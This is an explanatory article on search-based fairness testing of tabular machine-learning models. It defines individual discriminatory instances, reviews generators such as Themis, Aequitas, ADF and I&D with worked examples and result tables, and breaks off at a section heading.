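# Search-Based Fairness Testing of Machine-Learning Models with Paired Samples

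## What is an individual discriminatory instance?

Search-based fairness testing checks a trained machine-learning model for discrimination by running it on artificial inputs. A program called a test generator produces pairs of samples, each sample describing a person. The two samples in a pair differ only in a sensitive feature, an input such as gender, race or age that should not decide the outcome. (Many authors write "protected attribute" instead.) The generator searches for pairs on which the model's two predictions differ. Software engineers have worked on the method since about 2018, mostly for models that predict such things as income, credit risk or reoffending from tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column a feature.

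Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from four features: age, relationship, class of work and occupation. With categories coded as numbers, one person is {23, 1, 3, 7}, and the model predicts "false". If the age is changed to 33 and the other three values stay the same, the prediction becomes "true". Because age alone accounts for the difference, the sample {23, 1, 3, 7} is an individual discriminatory instance (IDI), which Du and Chen count as a fairness bug.

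The test shows that the prediction depends on age, but not whether it should. The model may be right if people do tend to earn more at 33 than at 23. The tester decides which features should not affect the prediction and names them as sensitive beforehand. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) note in *Fairness Testing* that discrimination in their sense is not necessarily bad, since software that recognises cats in pictures should discriminate between cats and dogs. A tester who expects a difference of that kind leaves the characteristic off the list of sensitive features.

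### The formal definition

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, state the definition as three conditions. Write D(x) for the label that the model gives to a sample x. Then x is a discriminatory instance if the input domain contains another sample x′ such that

1. x and x′ have the same value on every non-sensitive feature;
2. x and x′ differ on at least one sensitive feature;
3. D(x) ≠ D(x′).

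The conditions are symmetrical, so x′ is also a discriminatory instance, and one pair can add two instances to a tester's count. The input domain is the set of all combinations of permitted feature values, so x′ does not have to appear in any dataset. The three conditions also do not require that a person with those feature values could exist.

Because the definition requires a difference in "at least one" sensitive feature, a pair may differ on race, gender or both when both are sensitive. Du and Chen note that testers usually consider one sensitive feature at a time, even when the dataset has two or three. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) gives the example of a toy neural network with two inputs, only the first of which is sensitive. The network outputs 0 for [0, 5] and 1 for [6, 5], so [0, 5] is a discriminatory instance.

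Some models output a number rather than a label, and for these "different" needs a size. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, replace the third condition with

|f(x) − f(x′)| > γ,

where f is the model's output and γ is a threshold that the user sets. If the outputs are labels coded 0 and 1, any γ from 0 up to just below 1 gives the original condition back. With probabilities the two versions come apart. Suppose a bank lends when the predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, and γ is 0.1. A pair that scores 0.48 and 0.53 gets two different decisions but falls under the threshold. A pair that scores 0.55 and 0.95 gets the same decision twice and still counts as discrimination.

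### Why the test needs no correct answer

Testers of ordinary software need an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right. Machine-learning models rarely come with one. As Udeshi and colleagues point out, developers train a model on data because they find it hard to define the behaviour they want mathematically. An invented loan applicant also has no historical record to check the model's output against.

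The tester runs the model on x and x′ and compares the two outputs. Galhotra and colleagues use the equality of the outputs as the oracle. Nobody has to know whether the applicant deserved the loan, so a program can check as many invented applicants as computing time allows. However, the check does not measure accuracy. A model that refuses every applicant, for example, has no discriminatory instances. When the two outputs differ, the comparison alone does not show which decision was wrong.

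A model also passes the pair test if a developer deletes the sensitive column before training, because both samples of a pair then become the same input and must get the same output. Udeshi and colleagues explain that this deletion does not make a model fair, because other features often encode the missing one. Where ethnic groups live in particular parts of a city, for example, a model can recover ethnicity from an address. The pair test cannot detect discrimination in such a model. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), accordingly lists ignoring possible relationships between sensitive and non-sensitive features as a disadvantage of this definition.

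### Individual and group fairness

The definition of a discriminatory instance is one of several based on individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. Applying the general requirement takes a measure of how similar two people are. The pair definition, which Chen and colleagues call causal fairness, avoids the need for one by comparing only people with identical non-sensitive features. Counterfactual fairness, a related definition, also adjusts any features that the sensitive one influences. Usage is not entirely consistent. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) keeps the term "individual discriminatory instance" but updates non-sensitive features that depend on the sensitive feature when it flips that feature.

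Group fairness instead compares populations. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires that every group receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who merit that outcome, such as applicants with good credit. Equalized odds requires equal rates both among people who merit it and among those who do not.

Galhotra and colleagues show that a program can discriminate against individuals even when its group score shows no discrimination. In their example, a bank uses a program called LOAN to approve or refuse applicants, whose race is either green or purple. The group score is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, so if 40% of one group and 30% of the other get loans, the score is 10%. Suppose LOAN approves a green applicant and refuses an otherwise identical purple one, then does the reverse for another pair.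 The approval rates are equal and the group score is 0, although race decided all four cases. The score would also be 0 if LOAN lent to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants, even though it would be using different criteria for each group.

Suppose we count every possible combination of non-sensitive features once. Let a be the share of combinations for which only the green applicant gets the loan, and b the share for which only the purple applicant does. The group score is the difference in approval rates, |a − b|. The share of inputs that are discriminatory instances, which Galhotra and colleagues call the causal discrimination score, is a + b. If a and b are both 10%, they cancel out in the group score, which is 0, while the causal score is 20%. Because |a − b| is at most a + b, the group score cannot exceed the causal score over the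 full input domain, which Galhotra and colleagues prove for the general case.

They also used a tool named Themis to estimate both scores from random inputs for twenty program instances that make financial decisions. The clearest case was a decision tree designed to avoid discriminating by gender. Its group score for gender was 0.52% and its causal score was 11.27%. If those estimates were exact, the tree would have favoured one gender in about 5.9% of cases and the other in about 5.4%. Adding sensitive features can only raise the causal score, and this tree's score rose to 77.2% when gender, race and marital status could all vary.

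For most of the twenty instances, the two scores were close. In a few, the estimated group score was the higher one (8.90% against 7.20% in one case), presumably because of sampling error, since the exact group score cannot be higher. So cancellation does happen in trained models, but there is little evidence that it is common.

A program can also have unequal approval rates without having any discriminatory instances. The inequality between the scores holds when every combination of features counts equally, but a bank's real customers are not spread evenly across those combinations. If older customers have higher incomes and larger savings, a program that uses only income and savings will approve them at a higher rate, even though it has no discriminatory instances for age. Passing either test therefore does not guarantee passing the other. Even so, research on search-based testing has focused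 almost entirely on individual fairness. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies, of which two dealt with group fairness.

### The benchmark datasets and the number of possible inputs

Most experiments in the field train a model on one of a few public datasets and then test it. Five of these datasets are used especially often.

- Adult, also known as Census Income, describes people who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The model predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000.
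- German Credit holds 1,000 people with good or bad credit. It has no race feature and, as Galhotra and colleagues mention in a footnote, it merges gender with marital status, so a pair that differs "on gender" may differ on marital status too.
- Bank comes from the marketing campaigns of a Portuguese bank. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, gives the task as predicting whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit.
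- COMPAS takes its name from a risk-assessment program in use in US courts. It contains demographic data and criminal histories of defendants from Broward County, and the model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.
- Law School rests on a 1991 survey across 163 US law schools. In the description given by *Reranking individuals* (2024), the model predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam.

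These datasets are small beside the number of inputs that a model trained on them will accept. That number is the product of the number of values each feature can take, and it grows with every added feature. Du and Chen report it for the eight datasets in their experiments:

| Dataset | Features | Records available | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 12 | 20,708 | 9.20 × 10⁶ |
| Dutch | 12 | 60,420 | 3.58 × 10⁷ |
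| COMPAS | 13 | 6,172 | 1.45 × 10⁸ |
| Crime | 22 | 2,215 | 4.19 × 10⁸ |
| Adult | 11 | 45,222 | 4.81 × 10⁹ |
| German Credit | 20 | 1,000 | 8.85 × 10⁹ |
| Credit | 24 | 30,000 | 2.01 × 10¹² |
| KDD | 19 | 284,556 | 4.13 × 10¹⁵ |

KDD is a larger census dataset with the same income task as Adult. Adult's available records make up roughly one in 106,000 of the possible inputs, so a tester who flips the sensitive feature only in existing records leaves nearly all possible inputs untested.

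Testing every possible input is infeasible for the largest input spaces and possible but time-consuming for the others, at least for someone with a fast model on their own machine. At a million predictions per second, it would take about 131 years for KDD, a little over three weeks for Credit, 80 minutes for Adult, and nine seconds for Law School. An outside auditor who can send a thousand queries per second would need 56 days for Adult. The input spaces also grow quickly when numeric features such as income are divided more finely.

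### Testing as a search problem

Search-based software engineering offers a general way to choose what to test when a tester cannot try everything. Harman and Jones coined the term in 2001. Harman, McMinn and colleagues explain in *Search Based Software Engineering* that the approach restates an engineering task as optimisation over a large set of candidate solutions. It requires a way to represent the candidates and a fitness function that scores how good each one is. Generic algorithms then search for candidates with high fitness. Hill climbing, the simplest that uses fitness, starts from a random candidate and repeatedly moves to a similar one with higher fitness until no similar candidate is better. Purely random search does not use fitness and often misses solutions that occupy only a small part of the space. For conventional programs, tools such as EvoSuite already search in this way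 for unit tests that execute as much of the code as possible (*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, 2025).

In fairness testing, a candidate is a list of feature values, and a natural fitness is the gap between the model's outputs for the two samples of a pair. This gap is more useful to a search than whether the labels differ. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pair with probabilities 0.20 and 0.45 is not discriminatory, but it looks more promising than a pair with 0.20 and 0.21. Comparing only the labels would rate the two pairs the same. Optimisation usually aims for one good answer, such as the best design, but Du and Chen describe the goal of fairness testing as finding as many unique discriminatory instances as possible, so the search continues after it finds one.

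How well a generator can direct its search depends on its access to the model. Black-box generators use only inputs and outputs. *Latent Imitator* (2023) states the usual assumption that the tester has data samples and lists of the features and the sensitive features, but no knowledge of the model's internals. White-box generators also use the internals, especially the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Chen and colleagues add a grey-box category for testers with limited knowledge of the internals.

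The line between black-box and white-box methods is not always clear. Wang and colleagues present MAFT as a black-box generator because it estimates the gradient from outputs alone, by changing each feature slightly and recording how the predicted probability changes. *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists MAFT among the white-box tools. Wang and colleagues' label fits the usual criterion better, since MAFT never uses the model's internals. But MAFT requires probabilities, so an auditor who receives only "approved" or "refused" could not use it as it stands.

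## How is a pair of samples built, perturbed and checked?

Test generators choose samples in different ways, but most repeat the same short cycle. Du and Chen illustrate this cycle with samples that have five features, the first of which is sensitive.

1. The generator takes a starting sample, here {0, 7, 4, 5, 1}.
2. It creates a partner by changing only the sensitive feature, which gives {1, 7, 4, 5, 1}.
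3. It changes some non-sensitive features, in the same way in both samples. The 7 becomes 2, the 4 becomes 8 and the last value becomes 3, so the pair is now {0, 2, 8, 5, 3} and {1, 2, 8, 5, 3}.
4. It moves any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. In this example there is none.
5. It runs the model on both samples and compares the outputs.
6. If the outputs differ, it stores the samples, unless it has stored them before.

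If the model's outputs differ within both the original pair and the new one, the generator has found four discriminatory instances. The change in step 3, called a perturbation, has to be identical in both samples, because otherwise a non-sensitive feature could explain the difference in output. Some generators perturb a single sample first and then create its partners, which produces the same pair.

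The starting sample may come from a dataset or from random values. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, compared the two sources on four models without perturbing the samples. On average, 25% of the training records and 12% of the random samples were discriminatory instances. The records therefore gave the search a better start, although random samples can reach parts of the input space far from any record.

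A sensitive feature with more than two values gives each sample several partners. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator called ADF that tries the other values in turn and stops at the first one that changes the label. If none does, ADF perturbs the sample together with the partner whose output differs most from the sample's, since that pair is the most likely to end up with different labels.

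Step 4 is called clipping. It brings each feature's value into the permitted range separately, without checking that the change makes sense or that the values fit together. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset in which a person works 40 hours a week and has the country code 100, which stands for a missing value. ADF moves several features by 1, so the hours become 41 and the country code becomes 99. The highest permitted code is 39, so clipping sets the country to 39. The result is a discriminatory instance for gender, but a step of 1 has changed a missing country into a specific one.

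Clipping can also cancel a perturbation. In the same example, another feature was already at its minimum of 0, so lowering it had no effect. A generator that changed only that feature would produce the same sample again, which is one reason for the check in step 6. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published code of Themis, an early generator, produced duplicates and included them in its results.

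### Choices in the perturbation

Udeshi and colleagues define a perturbation as adding or subtracting 1 from one non-sensitive feature. Du and Chen draw a new value at random from the range or categories that occur in the data. Small steps keep the new pair close to the old one, which is useful if the old pair was discriminatory, because models usually give similar outputs for similar inputs. A random draw can cross the whole range at once, whereas getting from 9 to 2 takes seven steps of 1.

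The size of a step of 1 depends on how the tester has coded the feature. If age is coded in ten-year bands, a step of 1 is a decade. For a feature without a natural order, such as country, the countries coded 38 and 39 are no more alike than those coded 3 and 39, so a small step has no advantage over a random one.

The number of features to change is a similar choice between moving far and staying close. ADF does both. It may change many features at once while looking for a first discriminatory instance, as in the Adult example, where it changed five. It then changes one feature at a time. In the same example, it next lowers the working hours from 41 to 40, and the new sample is also discriminatory.

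Testing several sensitive features together multiplies the number of partners. With two genders, five races and nine age groups, a sample has 90 versions, so it has 89 partners. Udeshi and colleagues try every combination and consider this practical because the set of sensitive features is usually small. The pseudocode for ADF replaces one sensitive value at a time, so it would miss a sample whose label changes only when gender and race change together. This does not affect the experiments on tabular data, which use one sensitive feature each. *Fairness Invariants* divides the values of a sensitive feature into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Each sample then has a single partner, but the test can no longer compare two races in the same group.

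Some generators also perturb the sensitive feature, and Du and Chen give the one by Agarwal and colleagues as an example. The test remains valid if the generator then tries every sensitive value, because it compares the same set of versions whichever one it started from. However, a perturbation that changes only the sensitive feature, such as from {0, 7, 4, 5, 1} to {1, 7, 4, 5, 1}, wastes an attempt because it repeats a comparison the generator has already made.

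### An invented example

The following lender is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It scores each applicant's income i and savings s from 0 to 9 and records the applicant's group g, which is 0 or 1. It approves a loan if

2i + s + 3g ≥ 15.

The group is the sensitive feature, and belonging to group 1 is worth three points. Two applicants with the same income and savings but different groups get different decisions exactly when 2i + s is 12, 13 or 14, because only the applicant from group 1 then reaches 15. The lender refuses both if 2i + s is 11 or less and approves both if it is 15 or more.

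Suppose a generator starts with income 5 and savings 7. That makes 17 points before group is counted, so the lender approves both applicants. The generator lowers both incomes by 1, which leaves 15 points, and the lender still approves both. It then lowers both incomes to 3. Now the lender refuses the applicant from group 0, who has 13 points, but approves the applicant from group 1, who has 16. The generator stores both samples as discriminatory instances.

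These are all the combinations for which the decision depends on the group:

| Income | Savings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 9 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 7 | 0 |

Of the 100 combinations of income and savings, 15 produce a discriminatory pair, so 30 of the 200 inputs are discriminatory. On a grid of income against savings, these 15 combinations form a diagonal band just below the score at which everyone gets a loan.

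### Random generation with Themis

The simplest generator skips perturbation and draws a new random sample in every cycle. Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues used to estimate group and causal discrimination scores, takes this approach. The user supplies the program to test, the permitted values of every feature, a confidence level and an acceptable error. To estimate the causal score, Themis draws each feature uniformly at random, runs the program, then reruns it with the other values of the sensitive features until an output differs or no values remain. It caches all outputs so that it never runs the same input twice.

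The share of samples that turn out to be discriminatory, p, is the estimate of the causal score. After r samples its margin of error is

z √(p(1 − p) / r),

where z depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. Once Themis has drawn a minimum number of samples, it stops as soon as the margin is below the acceptable error. For the invented lender, where p is about 0.15, a margin of five percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 340 samples. This is more than the lender's 200 possible inputs, so it would be easier to test them all. But the size of the input space does not appear in the formula. The same 340 samples would be enough for a model with 10¹⁵ possible inputs and the same share of discriminatory ones.

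The formula works badly when discrimination is rare. Until a discriminatory sample is found, p and the margin are both 0, whatever the true share. If the true share is 1%, the first 100 samples contain no discriminatory sample about 37% of the time. With a minimum of 100 samples, Themis would stop in those cases and report a score of 0.

When discrimination is more common, the estimates can be close to the true value. In *Themis*, Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018) ran version 2.0 of the tool on a small loan program with a known rule. For incomes up to $50,000, the program refuses green and orange applicants and approves everyone else. Between $50,000 and $100,000 it does the opposite, and above that it approves everyone. Race therefore affects the decision in two of the three income brackets. Themis estimated the causal score at 66.9%, and the exact score is 66.7% if the brackets are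 equally likely.

These percentages are for inputs drawn uniformly, but real applicants are not distributed uniformly. Users who know how their population is distributed can give Themis a description of it or their own test suite. *FairLay-ML* (2023) raises the same concern and partially checks it by comparing both of Themis's scores with a group measure based on labelled data. Both scores correlated positively with that measure. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the least fair model by that measure also had a higher Themis group score than the fairest model.

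### Why pruning is sound

Themis can also search for every set of features whose score reaches a given threshold, such as 75%, instead of testing one set that the user names. A model with 13 features has 8,191 possible sets, so Themis needs a way to skip most of them.

Adding features to a set can never lower the discrimination score. A sample whose output changes when only gender changes also counts when gender and race may both vary, because the definition requires a difference in at least one of them. For group scores, dividing a group into subgroups leaves at least one subgroup with an approval rate at least as high as the whole group's and at least one with a rate at least as low, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates cannot shrink.

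Themis tests single features first, then sets of two, and so on. When a set reaches the threshold, every larger set that contains it must reach the threshold too, so Themis skips those sets. For the invented lender, the causal score is 15% for group, 45% for savings and 100% for income. With a threshold of 40%, savings and income both reach it. All four larger sets contain savings or income, so they reach it too (savings and group together score 60%, for example), and Themis tests only three of the seven sets.

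Galhotra and colleagues' proofs apply to exact scores, but Themis estimates them. If Themis wrongly estimates that a set's score is just above the threshold, it will skip larger sets whose true scores might be below it.

With a threshold of 75%, pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for causal discrimination and 2,849 for group discrimination. A few very large savings dominate these averages. The geometric means are 26 and 151, and for several models pruning saved less than half of the tests. Pruning helps most with models that discriminate heavily, because small sets reach the threshold early.

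### What Themis found in twenty program instances

Of the twenty instances Galhotra and colleagues tested, twelve came from methods designed to reduce discrimination and eight from standard machine-learning methods. Some of the worst results were among the twelve. The decision tree designed to avoid discriminating by gender had a gender score of 11.27% and a causal score of 38.40% for race. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent when combining their evidence, was designed to avoid discriminating by race. It scored 0.08% for race but 34.50% for gender. None of the eight standard instances scored above 3% for race or gender.

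Galhotra and colleagues suggest that avoiding discrimination on one feature may create it on another. The two cases fit that explanation, but there is only one trained instance for each combination of method, dataset and protected feature, so it is hard to tell how consistently the effect occurs.

Their most extreme figure is 98.1%, for a standard model trained on Adult when country and race could both vary. This is hard to reconcile with the same model's score of 0.05% for race alone. If changing race almost never alters the output, changing both features can alter it only through country, so country alone should score nearly as high. Yet country alone is not among the features listed for this model with scores of at least 5%. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

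### How many random samples are enough?

Suppose a share p of all inputs are discriminatory instances. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, 459 draws give a 99% chance. Nuclear safety analysts use the same calculation, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017) also list 459 simulation runs for 99% coverage and 99% confidence. For the invented lender, where p is 15%, 29 draws are enough.

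By the same formula, if 459 random samples contain no discriminatory instance, a tester can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs are discriminatory. So random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a model discriminates and, if p is not tiny, to find out whether it discriminates at all.

Collecting many instances takes far more draws. On average, n draws produce np instances, so the 459 draws yield four or five, and 10,000 instances take a million draws at the same rate. Udeshi and colleagues tested six income classifiers for gender discrimination and found that between 0.18% and 8.34% of random inputs were discriminatory. At the lower rate, a tester gets one instance per 556 samples on average.

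Agarwal and colleagues removed Themis's duplicate samples and compared it with their own guided generator on twelve combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, using about 1,000 samples for most of them. On average, 6.4% of Themis's samples were discriminatory, against 30.3% of the guided generator's. For sex in the Adult dataset, Themis found one discriminatory sample in 990, and the guided generator found 462 in 1,000. In a few cases, neither found many. For age in the Bank dataset, Themis found none and the guided generator found one, and on a fraud dataset, Themis found three and the guided generator found none.

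The result for Adult is possible because even a small share of its 4.81 billion possible inputs is a large number. One in a thousand would be nearly five million. The instances also seem to lie close together, since 450 of the 462 came from the part of the search that looks for samples similar to ones already found.

Random sampling cannot take advantage of clustering among discriminatory instances, because each draw ignores earlier results. If all the discriminatory instances lie in a region that makes up 1% of the input space, and half of the inputs there are discriminatory, a thousand random draws will find about five. A generator that stays in the region after its first hit could find about 500 in its next thousand samples. If the same number of instances were scattered evenly over the whole space, staying near the first one would not help.

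## Why search near instances already found?

In 2018, Udeshi and colleagues built Aequitas, the first fairness-testing generator to use the clustering of discriminatory instances. It searches broadly for discriminatory instances and then tests samples near the ones it finds. Chen and colleagues found in a survey that most search-based generators since then have used the same two phases.

In the global phase, Aequitas draws inputs uniformly at random from the whole input space and keeps the discriminatory instances. The local phase starts from each of these in turn and takes a fixed number of steps. At each step, it changes one non-sensitive feature by 1, tests the new sample, and stores it if it is discriminatory.

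The local phase is a walk in which each step starts from the previous step's sample, even if that sample was not discriminatory. It can therefore drift well away from its starting instance.

Later generators kept this structure but changed the steps. KOSEI, for example, perturbs every non-sensitive feature individually, whereas Aequitas perturbs one chosen at random. *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* presents EIDIG, a generator whose global phase searches for a diverse set of discriminatory instances and whose local phase searches near them for as many others as possible.

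The local phase finds nearly all the discriminatory instances. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ADF from 1,000 seeds on unrepaired models. ADF found an average of 361 discriminatory instances in the global phase and about 141,000 in total.

### Why neighbours tend to be discriminatory

The local phase relies on what Udeshi and colleagues call robustness, meaning that a small change to a model's input usually changes its output only slightly. Suppose a model predicts probabilities with a cut-off of 0.5, and no single step changes a probability by more than 0.02. A pair that scores 0.40 and 0.70 will stay discriminatory for at least four steps in any direction, because the lower score can rise only to 0.48 and the higher one can fall only to 0.62.

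For the neighbours of a discriminatory pair to be discriminatory too, the sensitive feature has to affect the output more than a typical step on another feature does. Robustness alone does not ensure this, because changing a person's gender is also a small change to the input, and it changed the decision in the original pair.

The invented lender meets this condition. It discriminates when 2i + s is 12, 13 or 14, where i is income and s is savings. An applicant with income 5 and savings 3 has 13 points. Raising or lowering savings by 1 gives 14 or 12, which are both discriminatory, while raising or lowering income by 1 gives 15 or 11, which are not. So two of the four neighbours are discriminatory, compared with 15% of random samples. The lender's 15 discriminatory combinations also form a chain in which each is one step from the next, so a local search that starts at any of them can reach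 all the others by passing only through discriminatory combinations.

Suppose belonging to group 1 is worth one point instead of three. The lender then discriminates only for the five combinations where 2i + s is exactly 14. One step in savings changes the score by 1 and one step in income changes it by 2, so no discriminatory combination has a discriminatory neighbour. From income 5 and savings 4, the nearest other discriminatory combination is income 6 and savings 2, three steps away.

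A trained model usually has more features than this lender, and some of them hardly affect its output. A discriminatory pair stays discriminatory after steps on those features, even when the sensitive feature has only a small effect.

### How Aequitas chooses its steps

Each step requires choosing which feature to change and whether to lower or raise it. Udeshi and colleagues compared three ways of making these choices.

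Aequitas random chooses among the non-sensitive features with equal probability and lowers or raises the chosen one with probability 0.5.

Aequitas semi-directed still chooses the feature at random but learns which direction to move it. For each feature p it keeps a probability v(p) of lowering the value, which starts at 0.5. After a step on p, it updates v(p) as follows:

- v(p) goes up by a fixed amount Δ if lowering p gave a discriminatory sample, or if raising p did not;
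- v(p) goes down by Δ if lowering p did not give a discriminatory sample, or if raising p did.

The value always stays between 0 and 1.

Aequitas fully directed also learns which features to change. The probability q(p) of choosing feature p starts at 1/n, where n is the number of non-sensitive features. When changing p produces a discriminatory sample, the generator adds a fixed amount to q(p), then divides all the probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Otherwise, it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

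Udeshi and colleagues set both fixed amounts to 0.001, which makes the learning slow. Moving v(p) from 0.5 to 1 takes 500 updates in the same direction. If there are ten non-sensitive features and only one of them has successful steps, that feature would need almost 590 of them to go from a 10% chance of selection to 50%. The generator does not reset the probabilities when it moves to a new starting instance, so a direction that worked in one part of the input space also influences the search in another.

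The rule for q(p) favours features that have little effect on the model, because changing them rarely stops a pair from being discriminatory. In the lender's band, away from the edges of the grid, two in three savings steps lead to another discriminatory sample, compared with one in three income steps. A fully directed search would therefore come to change savings more often than income. But each income level has at most three discriminatory values of savings, so a search that changed only savings would soon revisit the same samples.

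### Results on six classifiers

Udeshi and colleagues ran all three versions on the six income classifiers they had also tested with random inputs. The table gives the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory, with gender as the sensitive feature. An SVM (support vector machine) is a standard type of classifier, and the fair SVM is a version designed to avoid discrimination.

| Classifier | Random sampling | Aequitas random | Semi-directed | Fully directed |
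|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45 | 39.4 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| SVM | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.90 |
| Random forest | 8.34 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 6.65 |
| Ensemble | 8.23 | 22.3 | 36.1 | 37.9 |

For every classifier, the fully directed version's percentage was 4 to 20 times that of random sampling. It also needed 83% less time on average to find 10,000 discriminatory instances. For the neural network, the time fell from 6,157 seconds to 208.

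Most of the improvement came from searching nearby, even without learning. For each of the six classifiers, switching from random sampling to an undirected walk multiplied the percentage by a larger factor than adding learned probabilities then did. For the fair SVM, the undirected walk raised the percentage about elevenfold, and learning then nearly doubled it.

The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Even with full direction, just over 1% of the inputs generated for the ordinary SVM were discriminatory. These results are for one sensitive feature and one prediction task. Udeshi and colleagues also tried several values for the fixed amounts before choosing 0.001, and this tuning may have helped the two directed versions.

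### Where local search falls short

A local search can explore only the regions the global phase leads it to. If a separate cluster of discriminatory instances makes up 0.01% of the input space, 1,000 uniform draws have about a 10% chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the generator may report thousands of instances from another cluster and none from this one. A second run might find it because the draws would be different. Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021), in *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing*, point out that the results of random fairness testing vary from run to run.

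Learning can narrow the search further. Udeshi and colleagues warn that if the fixed amounts used to adjust the probabilities are too large, the probabilities can overshoot and the search may never explore some discriminatory regions. If the amounts are too small, the directed versions behave much like the random one.

The methods also differ in what they do after an unsuccessful step. Aequitas continues from the new sample, so it may spend a long time among samples that are not discriminatory. GRFT, the generator that Quan and colleagues developed, returns to the last discriminatory sample instead. This keeps the search near discriminatory samples, but it also prevents the search from crossing a gap of non-discriminatory ones. With the lender that gives group 1 a single extra point, every step from a discriminatory sample fails, so GRFT's local phase would never leave its starting instance,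 while Aequitas could reach the next discriminatory instance by chance.

### Choosing the seeds

Many later generators start from records in a dataset rather than from uniformly random inputs. ADF, EIDIG and the guided generator by Agarwal and colleagues sort the records into clusters of similar people, then take one record from each cluster in turn until they have enough seeds. This spreads the seeds over different kinds of people, but the selection doesn't depend on how the model treats them.

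*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) also uses the model. Its method, I&D, has four steps.

1. It changes the sensitive feature in every training record and leaves the other features and the label alone. Men become women and women become men, for example. A feature with more than two values gets a random new one.
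2. It trains a second model, which Ma and colleagues call the chiral model, on the altered records. If the original model favours men, the chiral model will tend to favour women.
3. It runs both models on every original record. Where their predictions differ, it checks whether the record is a discriminatory instance.
4. It groups the instances by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and takes seeds from each group in turn.

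The last step is meant to produce seeds that are discriminatory for different reasons. Two people with dissimilar features may belong in the same group if the model weighs those features the same way.

Ma and colleagues chose 1,000 seeds by each method for seven combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. On average, 4.1% of the random seeds were already discriminatory, compared with 11.2% of those chosen by clustering and 41.5% of those chosen by I&D. The team also ran four existing generators on I&D's seeds, with a limit of 100 seeds and 100 local steps from each instance found. The average number of discriminatory instances rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

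| Generator | With its own seeds | With I&D's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' generator | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

Aequitas accounts for more than 60% of the overall gain. In this experiment its global phase only checked the seeds it received, so about four of 100 random seeds would have given it a place to start a walk. I&D supplied many more, and the yield grew 26-fold. ADF and EIDIG gained less because their global phases can turn an ordinary seed into a discriminatory one.

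I&D may be more complicated than necessary. A tester could instead flip the sensitive feature in every record and keep the records whose prediction changes. For gender in the Adult dataset, whose training file has 32,561 records, this takes about 65,000 predictions. I&D needs the same number to run two models on each record, and it also requires training the second model. Ma and colleagues compared I&D with random choice and clustering, but not with this direct check. I&D's advantage over the direct check should be greater when the sensitive features have many combinations of values, because I&D still needs only two predictions per record to choose which records to check.

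Even discriminatory seeds can differ in how many others they lead to. In *FIPSER*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a heart disease model for age discrimination and found that three random seeds produced 0, 1,707 and 6,468 discriminatory pairs. On a diabetes dataset, three seeds produced 6,039, 6,081 and 5,910. They summarised this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all seeds yield the same number of pairs and approaches 1 when a few seeds yield almost all the pairs. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 over 22 combinations of dataset and sensitive feature.

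Their method, FIPSER, ranks the available records by two estimates before the search begins. The first, calculated from the model's gradient, is how easily a change in the sensitive feature could alter the prediction. It helps predict whether the global phase will succeed. The second is how unusual the record is, which FIPSER uses to predict the yield of the local phase. This is measured by the record's average distance from all other records, with more weight on the features and internal values that matter most to the model.

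The distance measure is based on the assumption, which need not be true, that unusual records tend to lie close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change can alter the outcome. For example, an applicant with the highest possible income and savings may be very unusual, but the invented lender would approve that person whatever their group.

The ranking helped in the experiments. With 100 seeds chosen by FIPSER rather than at random, ADF found 46% more discriminatory pairs, EIDIG 88% more, and DICE, another generator for neural networks, 42% more. A fourth generator, NeuronFair, found only 9% more. At least 86 of every 100 random seeds already succeeded in its global phase, which left little room for improvement.

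Choosing seeds by clustering did no better overall than choosing them at random in these experiments. For age in the Adult dataset, ADF found 26,434 pairs from clustered seeds and 32,459 from random ones. Clustering gave Ma and colleagues more seeds that were already discriminatory, but it does not reliably increase the final count.

### More starting instances or longer walks?

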